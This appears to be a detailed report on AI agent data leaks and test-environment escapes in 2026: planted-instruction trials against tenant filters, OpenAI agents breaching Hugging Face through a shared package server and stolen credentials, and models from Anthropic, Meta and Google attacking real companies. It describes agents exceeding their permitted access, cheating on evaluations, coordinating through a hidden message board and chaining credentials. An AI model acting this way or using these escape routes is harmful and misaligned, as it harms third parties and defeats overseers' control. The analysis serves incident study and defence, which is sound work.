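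| Version of the tool | Trials | Agents that tried to get the other hotel's data | Requests the tool served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel input, with entitlement check | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel input | 56 | At least 24 | 0 |
| Hotel input, check and written rule | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The check stopped none of the attempts, and was not meant to, because the user was entitled to the hotel's data. That also makes it debatable whether these 26 cases were leaks. A manager who asks for a comparison of her own hotels should probably get one. Baig and colleagues reply that nobody can tell from the request alone whether a comparison is legitimate, so the server needs other evidence of what the user has authorised.

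The trials with planted instructions are clearer because the instruction did not come from the manager. With the hotel input in place, 46 of 132 such trials leaked. The older GPT model and Gemini each obeyed a fake system directive in all 18 trials, while Claude and the newer GPT-5.6 models never did. When the instruction was hidden in a guest's note, Gemini obeyed in 9 of 18 trials and the older GPT model in none. A company that relies on its model to notice such tricks could lose that protection by switching models.

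The written rule worked as well as removing the input, but the team tested it only on Claude and GPT-5.6, which had resisted every planted instruction without it. The rule made a difference with the plausible request, which Claude had followed in all 18 trials before the team added the rule. It is unknown how well the rule would work on the more easily misled models.

Removing the input was not enough, because in 12 of the 56 trials agents got around the tool by changing the stored record of which hotel their session covered. The production system instead identifies the hotel in a signed token that the agent can't alter. It rejected all seven kinds of missing, expired or altered credentials that the team tried.

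### Where the session is not enough

Staff who can access several tenants remain the hard case. Each session in the trials covered one hotel, but in the production system the signed token lists every hotel the user may see, and the filter admits rows from all of them. The system's stated goal is to keep agents within their user's entitlement, so it does little to separate the hotels of a manager who has thirty. If a tool has to work on one hotel, the agent picks it from a list of permitted hotels, and a planted instruction could influence that choice just as it influenced the old input.

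A stricter design would have the user pick the hotel on a screen that the agent can't operate, then issue a token for that hotel only. Comparing hotels would require a session that lists the ones to compare. The user has to make a few more clicks, but the server gets evidence of the user's intent, which it otherwise wouldn't have.

A tool can also have the correct tenant while its database connection has the wrong one. Opening a connection is slow, so applications usually keep a pool of open ones and reuse them. If a connection is still set to the last user's tenant when the next user gets it, that user reads the wrong tenant's data, and nothing unusual appears in the logs. To prevent this, Baig and colleagues opened a new connection for every request. That took a median of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, partly because they connected over a private network link.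 They now think reusing connections and resetting the tenant each time is worth reconsidering, but a missed reset would cause the same leak.

Queries that combine tables can omit the tenant filter too. A filter on bookings returns only one hotel's bookings, but each booking points to a guest record, and the guest table may be shared. In the hotel data, 15.72% of the rows in one such relationship pointed to a record that belonged to another tenant. Every such record the team inspected held a name and a telephone number. An unfiltered query would have returned them without any attack, so the software has to apply the tenant filter to every table it queries.

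Baig and colleagues built their production tenant filter into the application, which sends all its queries through one module. Any code that bypasses that module can read every tenant's rows. If the database enforced the filter itself, such code would get an error. They tested database filtering on a local copy, since changing the production database requires approval, and found it was also faster for users with many hotels. For a user with 20 hotels, a query took 1.5 seconds with the database's filter and 10.1 seconds with the application's. They attribute most of the application's slowness to a missing index, so better indexing might remove much of the difference.

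### What still leaks when each tenant has its own model

Operators can avoid most of these problems by sharing less. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) described a design that gives each department its own model instance, document database and conversation memory. They simulated human resources, finance and research departments, each with confidential documents such as salary records and budget plans. They then asked each department's model for the others' secrets and report that no prompt succeeded, as one would expect if the model had no connection to the other departments' documents.

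They also attacked the surrounding infrastructure. In 35 attempts to guess or exploit database credentials, they got into two tenants' databases. Then they checked 20 log entries that a tenant could see, and two contained leaked information.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two results into a defence rate of 92% over 55 tests, but the results involve different kinds of failure. The database attempts were break-ins, and stronger passwords would have stopped some of them. The log leak needed no attacker, because a logging system shared by all tenants recorded pieces of their text or session details and then showed them to the wrong tenant. If 10% of entries contained leaked information, a tenant who could see 1,000 entries a day would find about 100 of them, though a sample of 20 is too small to give a reliable rate.

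The design is also supposed to delete each conversation and its documents when the session ends. In 4 of 30 trials, the copy on the server remained because of a network failure, a crashed program or a file locked by another process, and the client did not retry the deletion. A leftover file is harmless as long as only its owner can reach it, but a misdirected log, a reused disk or a stolen credential could expose it.

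## How did OpenAI's test environment reach Hugging Face's live systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment with no direct internet access and entered Hugging Face's production systems. They got out through an internal server that supplied software packages to many of OpenAI's research workloads. They then uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing software, and used credentials they found there to gain further access.

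OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published long accounts, and each had access to different evidence. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, draws on the company's platform logs and on logs the agents left on an outside machine, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. It could examine the agents' own runs, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

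The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. By every account they left their environment to cheat on the tasks, but the accounts differ on whether they were looking for the solutions or a way to fool the automatic scorer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so containment depended on the infrastructure.

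### No internet, but a shared package server

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python, and controlled the container's network access separately. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access. Others could read web content through a central cache that enforced OpenAI's rules.

Programs usually depend on packages written by other people, which developers normally download from public registries. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact those registries directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Containers requested packages from Artifactory, which could connect to the internet to download them.

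The containers therefore had no direct internet access, but they could connect to the Artifactory server, which did. This was safe only as long as Artifactory fetched nothing except packages. If an agent could make it fetch something else, the server would become a confused deputy, using its internet access on behalf of an agent that had none.

Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, although OpenAI wanted its network controls to show which model had done what. The shared credential also weakened the separation between runs, which OpenAI meant to isolate from one another in most settings. Each run was in effect a tenant, and all of them could leave files for the others on the shared server.

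Agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April. On 12 May, one left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and the server gradually became a message board. The shared credential already let agents leave and read files, so this required no software flaw. After 8 July, a new version of the board let agents share any credential they found with agents in other runs. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that reviewed the events of 7 to 13 July, identified 1,200 agents that had used the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

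### From package downloads to administrator rights

On 26 May, agents first used Artifactory as a relay to outside addresses. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed some instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym became administrators of the server by combining the shared credential with the flaw in Artifactory's token renewal function described earlier. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own, so they no longer depended on the shared credential. By 29 June they could also run commands on the server by installing plugins.

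Workloads install what their package server sends them, so an administrator of the server could use it to get into their containers. Agents tried something similar in July, when they replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's store with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had used the replacement.

### Two warnings and a restart

On 27 June, the day after the agents became administrators, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a systematic search for services that accept connections) in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

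The agents kept control of the server for another week. Late on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable, and on 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised package stores and plugins that could run commands. They concluded that someone had administrator-level control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after opening the incident.

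OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable token functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The cybersecurity evaluations restarted on 7 July.

These changes closed the route to administrator rights that OpenAI knew about, but the containers could still connect to Artifactory, and Artifactory to the internet. Removing the shared credential also did not give each workload its own identity. The rebuilt server still answered some unauthenticated requests, and on 9 July it issued anonymous tokens valid for a year. The agents tried to use those tokens to gain administrator rights but failed.

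OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the restart partly to poor internal communication. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had noticed it in May and responders had seen it again on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have" triggered a faster response, while its technical report, published the same day, says "could have".

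Stopping the flagged run in June would probably not have been enough, because agents in other runs used the same package server. Asking why that server could relay a sandbox's traffic would have helped more.

### Out through the rebuilt server

On 6 July, agents tried and failed three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. They succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart and less than two days after the rebuild, by finding another way to make Artifactory fetch outside content for them.

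On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines around their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The controls therefore worked even against an agent that had already broken out of its container. However, they made an exception for the package server, Artifactory, and the agent got out only after going through it.

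Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic segregation failure, since every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access. OpenAI puts more weight on previously unknown flaws. JFrog's release notes for the repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The two explanations are compatible, because software as complex as a package server will probably have undiscovered flaws, and giving it internet access lets anyone who can send it requests use some of them to get out.

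### Modal and the customer's open application

The agents then needed a machine outside OpenAI that they could use freely. A customer of Modal, a cloud platform for AI workloads, had put an application online to run CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym. The agents found this application, which ran code sent to it, and used it to take full control of the customer's container. They sent traffic through the container and ran much of the Hugging Face intrusion from it.

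The sources disagree about whether the application required authentication. OpenAI's technical report and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* describe an endpoint that required none. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference in August, describes a weak API key. OpenAI's event list also mentions agents sharing a key for the application. Perhaps the application had a key but did not require it for every function. Either way, the customer's access control failed.

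The accounts also differ on when this happened. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first commands with full control at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI's earliest record of code running there is from 08:30. Hugging Face recovered its logs from the container, so the earlier time is probably more accurate.

The agents stayed inside one customer's container on Modal, and Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its platform or its tenant isolation. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. But tenant isolation doesn't restrict the connections a tenant makes to the rest of the internet. By taking over the container, the agents gained the outbound network access (egress) that OpenAI had tried to deny them.

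From 9 to 13 July, the agents also stored credentials and files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The company hosts software packages and container images. The agents had found a login for the account in a public archive of leaked text. OpenAI found no evidence that they affected anything at the company beyond that account.

### What each Hugging Face credential opened

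Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, and its production workers open them to display their contents. A flaw in the software that opens these files could therefore expose a production machine to anyone who could upload a dataset, so the agents did not need a network path from the Modal container to Hugging Face's clusters. The container had no such path.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the tokens with other agents. Early on 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made a worker return its settings, including passwords and keys. Later that day they used a separate flaw to run commands on a worker, and eventually on 41 workers. The compromised workers fetched further instructions from a dataset on Hugging Face and sent their results back the same way, so the agents didn't have to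 connect to the cluster from outside.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 user tokens | A public dataset | The users' accounts, with the right to upload |
| Passwords and keys in a worker's settings | A data-processing worker | Cloud storage and an internal database |
| The machine's temporary credentials | The metadata service | The cluster's control plane, under the machine's identity |
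| Tokens for the storage driver | The control plane, on request | The right to create pods anywhere in the cluster |
| VPN key | The cluster's secrets | Hugging Face's internal network |
| Connector credential | The cluster's secrets | A list of about 54 cluster destinations, and administrator rights on several clusters |
| Signing key | The cluster's secrets | Forged tokens that worked with an internal storage service |
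| Code-repository key | The cluster's secrets | Private source code, of which the agents copied four repositories |

Several of Hugging Face's choices made it possible to use one credential to obtain another. Pods could reach the metadata service, so code running in a worker could collect the credentials of the machine it ran on. Wiz had done the same in Hugging Face's model-hosting cluster in 2024, and Hugging Face had said that it resolved the issues Wiz found, but the dataset workers evidently could still reach the service. Hugging Face has since blocked access for all pods, which Delinea considers the most valuable single change in the chain.

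The machine's identity alone could do little. When one agent used it to request the cluster's secrets, the control plane refused. But agents could also use it to obtain tokens for the cluster's storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that the control plane issued these tokens through a documented function, so nobody stole them. The storage driver was allowed to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no policy rejected pods with full access to the machine they ran on. At 19:53 on 11 July the agents created such a pod and took control of the machine.

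They could then read the cluster's secrets, including the object with 136 keys. As trackr.live notes, encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped, because the control plane decrypts them for any caller allowed to read them.

Hugging Face protected its source code with network restrictions and a login, which should have been independent barriers. The agents got past both with keys from the cluster's secrets, using the VPN key for the network restrictions and the repository key for the login. Over the campaign, they enrolled devices in the internal network 181 times, including the Modal container. This is the common-cause failure from the earlier formula, with the secret store as the shared cause.

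### How much did the connector open?

The connector credential belonged to a tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. It had administrator rights on all of them, which noze describes as a provisioning error.

The two companies differ on how much access this credential gave the agents. OpenAI reports that the agents listed about 54 cluster destinations and gained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. In another connected cluster, agents also created a pod with full access to its host machine. Hugging Face reports that the agents became administrators of most of the clusters that used the credential.

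The two accounts seem to differ partly because the companies counted different things. Administrator rights are not read-only, so OpenAI's phrase probably describes how the agents used the access. The 54 destinations are those the tool listed, and neither account shows that the agents entered all of them. Hugging Face's account is more useful for judging how much damage the credential could have allowed, and OpenAI's for judging what the agents are known to have done with it.

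According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The starting time is less certain. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents read a worker's token at 10:10 on 11 July, whereas OpenAI says the first command ran on a worker at 16:07. Both times fit the total. The agents gained administrator rights through the connector at 22:43, about 12 and a half hours after 10:10. Thirteen hours from 16:07 ends shortly after 05:00 on 12 July, and OpenAI says the agents created pods in other clusters early that morning.

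The accounts conflict more directly about how the signing key was used. According to Delinea, Hugging Face had in July seen forged tokens used to read only the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. OpenAI could follow the agents' side of the download, so its account is probably more complete on this point.

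The two accounts also appear to differ on how many machines were compromised. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which agents ran commands, while trackr.live, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, describes a group of pods that kept restarting themselves on 11 machines. These figures may be consistent, since one machine can run several workers.

### What the agents took and what held

Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows that the company recovered 17,613 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. By noze's daily figures, 7,677 of them (44%) took place on 11 July, when the agents reached the secrets and the connector. Most of the actions achieved nothing, and according to Hatagale, only 56 moved data out.

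According to Hugging Face's summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym. The agents also read some operational records of searches on the dataset service. OpenAI's list is hard to match with Hugging Face's because it doesn't count datasets and instead gives individual items, including the 731-megabyte file, a 16-megabyte private archive and ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset.

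The agents took only five datasets, but this is weak evidence that customers' data was well protected, because the credentials could probably have opened more. Better evidence is that several controls refused requests, including the cloud permissions and the address restrictions on the main production database. The agents did enter an internal database, but it showed no changes and no bulk copying.

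Hugging Face's dataset software also had a list of permitted web addresses, and it rejected every attempt to make a worker fetch data from elsewhere, including from the metadata service. The agents then had the worker read files on its own disk, which the list did not cover.

Hugging Face's released software also appears to have been safe. Agents altered a private code repository, opened a draft request to merge their changes and triggered an automatic build. The draft was closed without a merge. According to trackr.live, a policy on what builds may execute stopped harmful changes to the build scripts. noze's summary that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches is hard to reconcile with the altered repository, but both companies agree that no change reached users. Hugging Face also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

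### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's monitoring linked the signals as parts of one attack, but it did not raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team, which delayed the response. The last recovered action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible.

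OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual identity-related activity around Artifactory. On 20 July, nine days after the first production secrets left Hugging Face, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because the intruder had taken them, and it had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

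Meanwhile, agents had compromised the package server twice more. On 13 July they exploited another unknown flaw and copied the server's signing key. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents based on a different experimental model used the key material left behind to regain administrator access. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store and became administrators of a research cluster. OpenAI considers this activity separate from the route into Hugging Face, but the package server was central to both. Responders then stopped the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these workloads and begun a wider redesign.

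### Would better identity controls have stopped it?

noze concludes that the chain broke on identities and not on code. trackr.live makes a more careful argument, that after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, nearly every step used a credential the systems were built to accept or a right they had already granted. It adds that this is still privilege escalation, because an overly broad right is a defect even if nobody exploits a software bug.

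The earlier test for past breaches gives a more precise answer by removing one element at a time and checking what remains reachable. OpenAI in effect ran one of these tests when it removed the shared credential. The other results in the table are inferences from the two companies' accounts.

| If only this had been different | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No shared credential for the package server | The agents still get out | OpenAI removed it by 6 July, and they were out on 8 July |
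| No internet access for the package server | No way out through the server | Direct connections failed even for an agent that controlled its virtual machine |
| No exposed Hugging Face user tokens | Perhaps only a delay | Ordinary users can upload datasets too |
| No flaws in dataset processing | No entry by the recorded routes | Both routes into the workers needed a flaw |
| Cluster secrets out of reach from the workers' machines | Damage mostly within one cluster, plus some cloud storage and an internal database | The VPN, connector and signing keys all came from those secrets |
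| A separate connector credential for each cluster | Fewer clusters, but still the internal network and source code | The other keys would still have been in the secrets |

An identity failure explains how the agents first became administrators at OpenAI, but their escape depended instead on flaws in the Artifactory server and on the decision to let it connect to the internet. The agents were already using Artifactory as a relay in May, a month before they became administrators, and they did so again in July after OpenAI had removed the shared credential.

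At Hugging Face, the agents needed the software flaws to get in, and the credentials determined how much they could reach afterwards. The cluster's secrets mattered most. The user tokens that started the intrusion mattered least, even though they are the most familiar kind of credential leak.

Removing one flaw at a time probably makes the flaws look more important than they were, because the test doesn't account for how the agents responded when a control blocked them. They looked for another route and often found one. Repairing only one of the two dataset flaws would have left the other in place. At OpenAI, the repairs of 6 July delayed the agents by less than two days.

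The companies also could not have repaired flaws that nobody had reported to them, but they could have known in advance that the package server had internet access, that pods could reach the metadata service, and that one credential administered many clusters. They had chosen each of these settings or left it at its default, and they could have changed it without knowing which flaw an intruder would find.

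## What do other escapes from test environments have in common?

In late 2023, intruders read the email of several Microsoft executives after entering through an old test environment. No AI was involved. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests that were supposed to stay offline. OpenAI's agents needed a previously unknown software flaw to get out, but most of these models used a connection that somebody had left open.

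### An old test tenant at Microsoft

Microsoft attributes the 2023 intrusion to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes a password spray, in which intruders try a few common passwords on many accounts. The group tried only a limited number of accounts and sent its traffic through home internet connections, so the failed logins attracted little attention. It got into an old test tenant through an account without multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.

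The group then found an old test application that still had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment and used those rights to give its own applications access to corporate mailboxes. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* (2024) describes this as a move from the test tenant to the company's main production tenant.

Microsoft says its current rules would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today, which would probably have stopped this entry. Removing the application's corporate rights would have protected the mailboxes however the group got in, because the application was the only recorded link between the test tenant and corporate mail. Microsoft now advises customers to look for applications with such rights and remove any they no longer need.

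Microsoft detected the activity on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began in late November. Its investigators traced the intrusion through logs of the interface that programs use to read mail. A week after detecting it, Microsoft (2024) announced that the group had read a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft had no evidence then that the group had reached source code.

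Microsoft (2024) reported that by March the group had used information from the stolen mail to enter some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. The mail contained secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, so the company had to warn them too. It found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July 2026, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs.

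All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that tests models for several AI companies, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection before the review.

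In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from the fictional company, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked it instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic does not name the weakness at this company, but says that across the incidents the models relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. In its fuller September assessment, Anthropic (2026) adds that one run deleted a user's account and collected users' chat histories.

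Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside its exercise that gave it access to the real internet. The exercise also contained instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. The model published a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

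Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One company's scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Like Hugging Face's dataset workers, the scanner handled files from strangers while holding credentials to other systems.

The remaining run involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model went looking for it and reached the internet through the exercise's other machines. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into systems at addresses close to its original target's, believing they were other contestants' machines. One company had left credentials on a public debugging page. The model eventually recognised the company's name as real and stopped.

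Anthropic's first review missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it got out by the same path as the research model and entered a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator rights.

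Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no other case as serious.

### Can a prompt keep a model inside?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September and now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning about the evidence and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

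The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way. Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with changes to what the models saw. When a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came just before Mythos 5's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

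Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the company in about 67% of replays with the evidence and 69% without it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. An explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

Edited replays are only an approximation, and Anthropic used other models to grade many of the results. Still, each incident run involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so an instruction that loses half its effect in three steps is a poor substitute for a closed network. Clearer prompts would probably have prevented some of the attacks. Anthropic thinks none would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

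### The testing company's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the problem to a single scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's staff had invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. Because internet access was on, models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the real domain. In one case, a model moved on to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

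Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. Ordinary monitoring tools are of little help because hacking exercises constantly produce suspicious activity. Irregular also argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet.

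The low rate is consistent with Anthropic's count of about one in 23,500 runs, but it is less reassuring given how many tests the laboratories run. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company with 141,006 runs would expect about 14 incidents.

Irregular's single scenario is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three incidents and another challenge for the fourth. The matching name explains the Opus 4.7 attack but not the harmful package, the research model's scan or the password file. Irregular may be treating the shared internet problem as one issue, but that problem is broader than one badly named company.

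Irregular also thinks the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could exploit it. Most leading models may have that ability, but Anthropic found large differences in their behaviour. In its simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic cautions that the automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so the gap between models is more informative than the rates.

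Outside commentators tend to see a wider problem than one company's naming mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls it a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one supplier built the environments in all four Anthropic cases. Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of these incidents, concludes that testing models' ability to attack is "a spectacularly risky business" and that every laboratory needs to watch its test environments closely.

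### What Meta, Google and OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testers, one of them Irregular, had found its models acting beyond their test boundaries. According to the passage Willison quotes, a model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target.

Meta confirmed its case the next day. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports Meta's explanation that a configuration error by Irregular gave the model internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls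 Meta's statement very brief and vague.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one company had the same name as a fictional target, and that Gemini guessed a password there. In the other two cases, the model searched the web for the company's name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said Gemini believed the sites were within the scope of the test and Google had made sure the companies knew, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

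Google did not disclose the breaches until The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It considered an announcement unnecessary because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises the months of silence. Irregular had told all the affected laboratories in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular wrote in its August postmortem that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, though Google had not yet made any.

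### A test that was online on purpose

The second tester in OpenAI's announcement was the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For its tests from 25 to 28 July, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to the AISI paper that Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two challenges. Most of these cases involved Mythos 5, and some involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

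In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to persuade the maintainers of an open-source project to accept harmful code. A bystander recognised the code as malware and publicly warned the others. AISI reports that the agents' attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm. CyberScoop adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub access tokens that another agent had left behind.

AISI's figures are not directly comparable with Irregular's, because AISI counted attempted actions and Irregular mostly counted intrusions. But they suggest that the danger is much higher when the internet is readily available and the task gives a model reason to use it.

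### The cases compared

The table gives the delay between an incident and its discovery by the organisation responsible for the test or environment.

| Case | Path outward | Identity gap | Time to detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Old test application with corporate rights | Account with a guessable password and no second proof; rights nobody had removed | Six or seven weeks | Microsoft's security team |
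| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Internet access through the exercise's machines | Administrator password in a file | About seven months | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct internet access | Not specified for this company | Up to about three months | Anthropic's July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Internet access with credentials found in the exercise | Scanner exposed its own credentials | Up to about three months | Anthropic's July review, though PyPI had removed the package |
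| Anthropic research model | Internet access through the exercise's machines | Credentials on a public debugging page | Up to about three months | Anthropic's July review |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Mistaken internet access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Irregular, according to OpenAI |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Mistaken internet access | Not disclosed; Meta cites a software vulnerability | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
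| Google's Gemini | Mistaken internet access | A guessable password and two sets of published credentials | About two months | Irregular told the laboratories in late July |
| AISI's tests | Intended internet access | Tokens left by another agent, in one case | About a week at most | AISI, and a bystander in the worst case |

Anthropic dates the earliest of its first three incidents to April, so the longest detection delay among them was about three months. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Microsoft detected a careful human intruder sooner than Anthropic detected its own models, probably because Microsoft was monitoring live mail, while Anthropic automatically reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the tests had run.

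### Which of these crossed a tenant boundary?

Only the Microsoft breach clearly crossed a tenant boundary in the strict sense. The intruders moved from a test tenant to the corporate tenant, which were separate units on the same identity system. But both tenants belonged to Microsoft, and the system was enforcing rights that somebody had granted, so the breach doesn't show that one customer could have entered another's tenant.

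Two of the Anthropic cases come close to a cross-tenant breach. The research model attacked machines at neighbouring addresses, and the early Opus 4.6 noted that a server it had found was in the same address range as its target. The owners of these machines were probably customers of the same cloud provider. But the research model got in through an application that was open to the whole internet, so it didn't have to break the provider's separation between customers. Anthropic gives too little detail about the Opus 4.6 case to rule out that the model broke that separation.

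In the other cases, the models went from a test to live systems over the public internet, so restricting the test's egress would have protected the organisations they reached. Stronger isolation between tenants would not have helped, because those organisations were not known to share any infrastructure with the test.

### The causes that recur

The most common cause was isolation that was stated but not enforced. In Irregular's tests, the companies believed the machines were offline, and Anthropic's prompts told the models so, but no network control kept them offline. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

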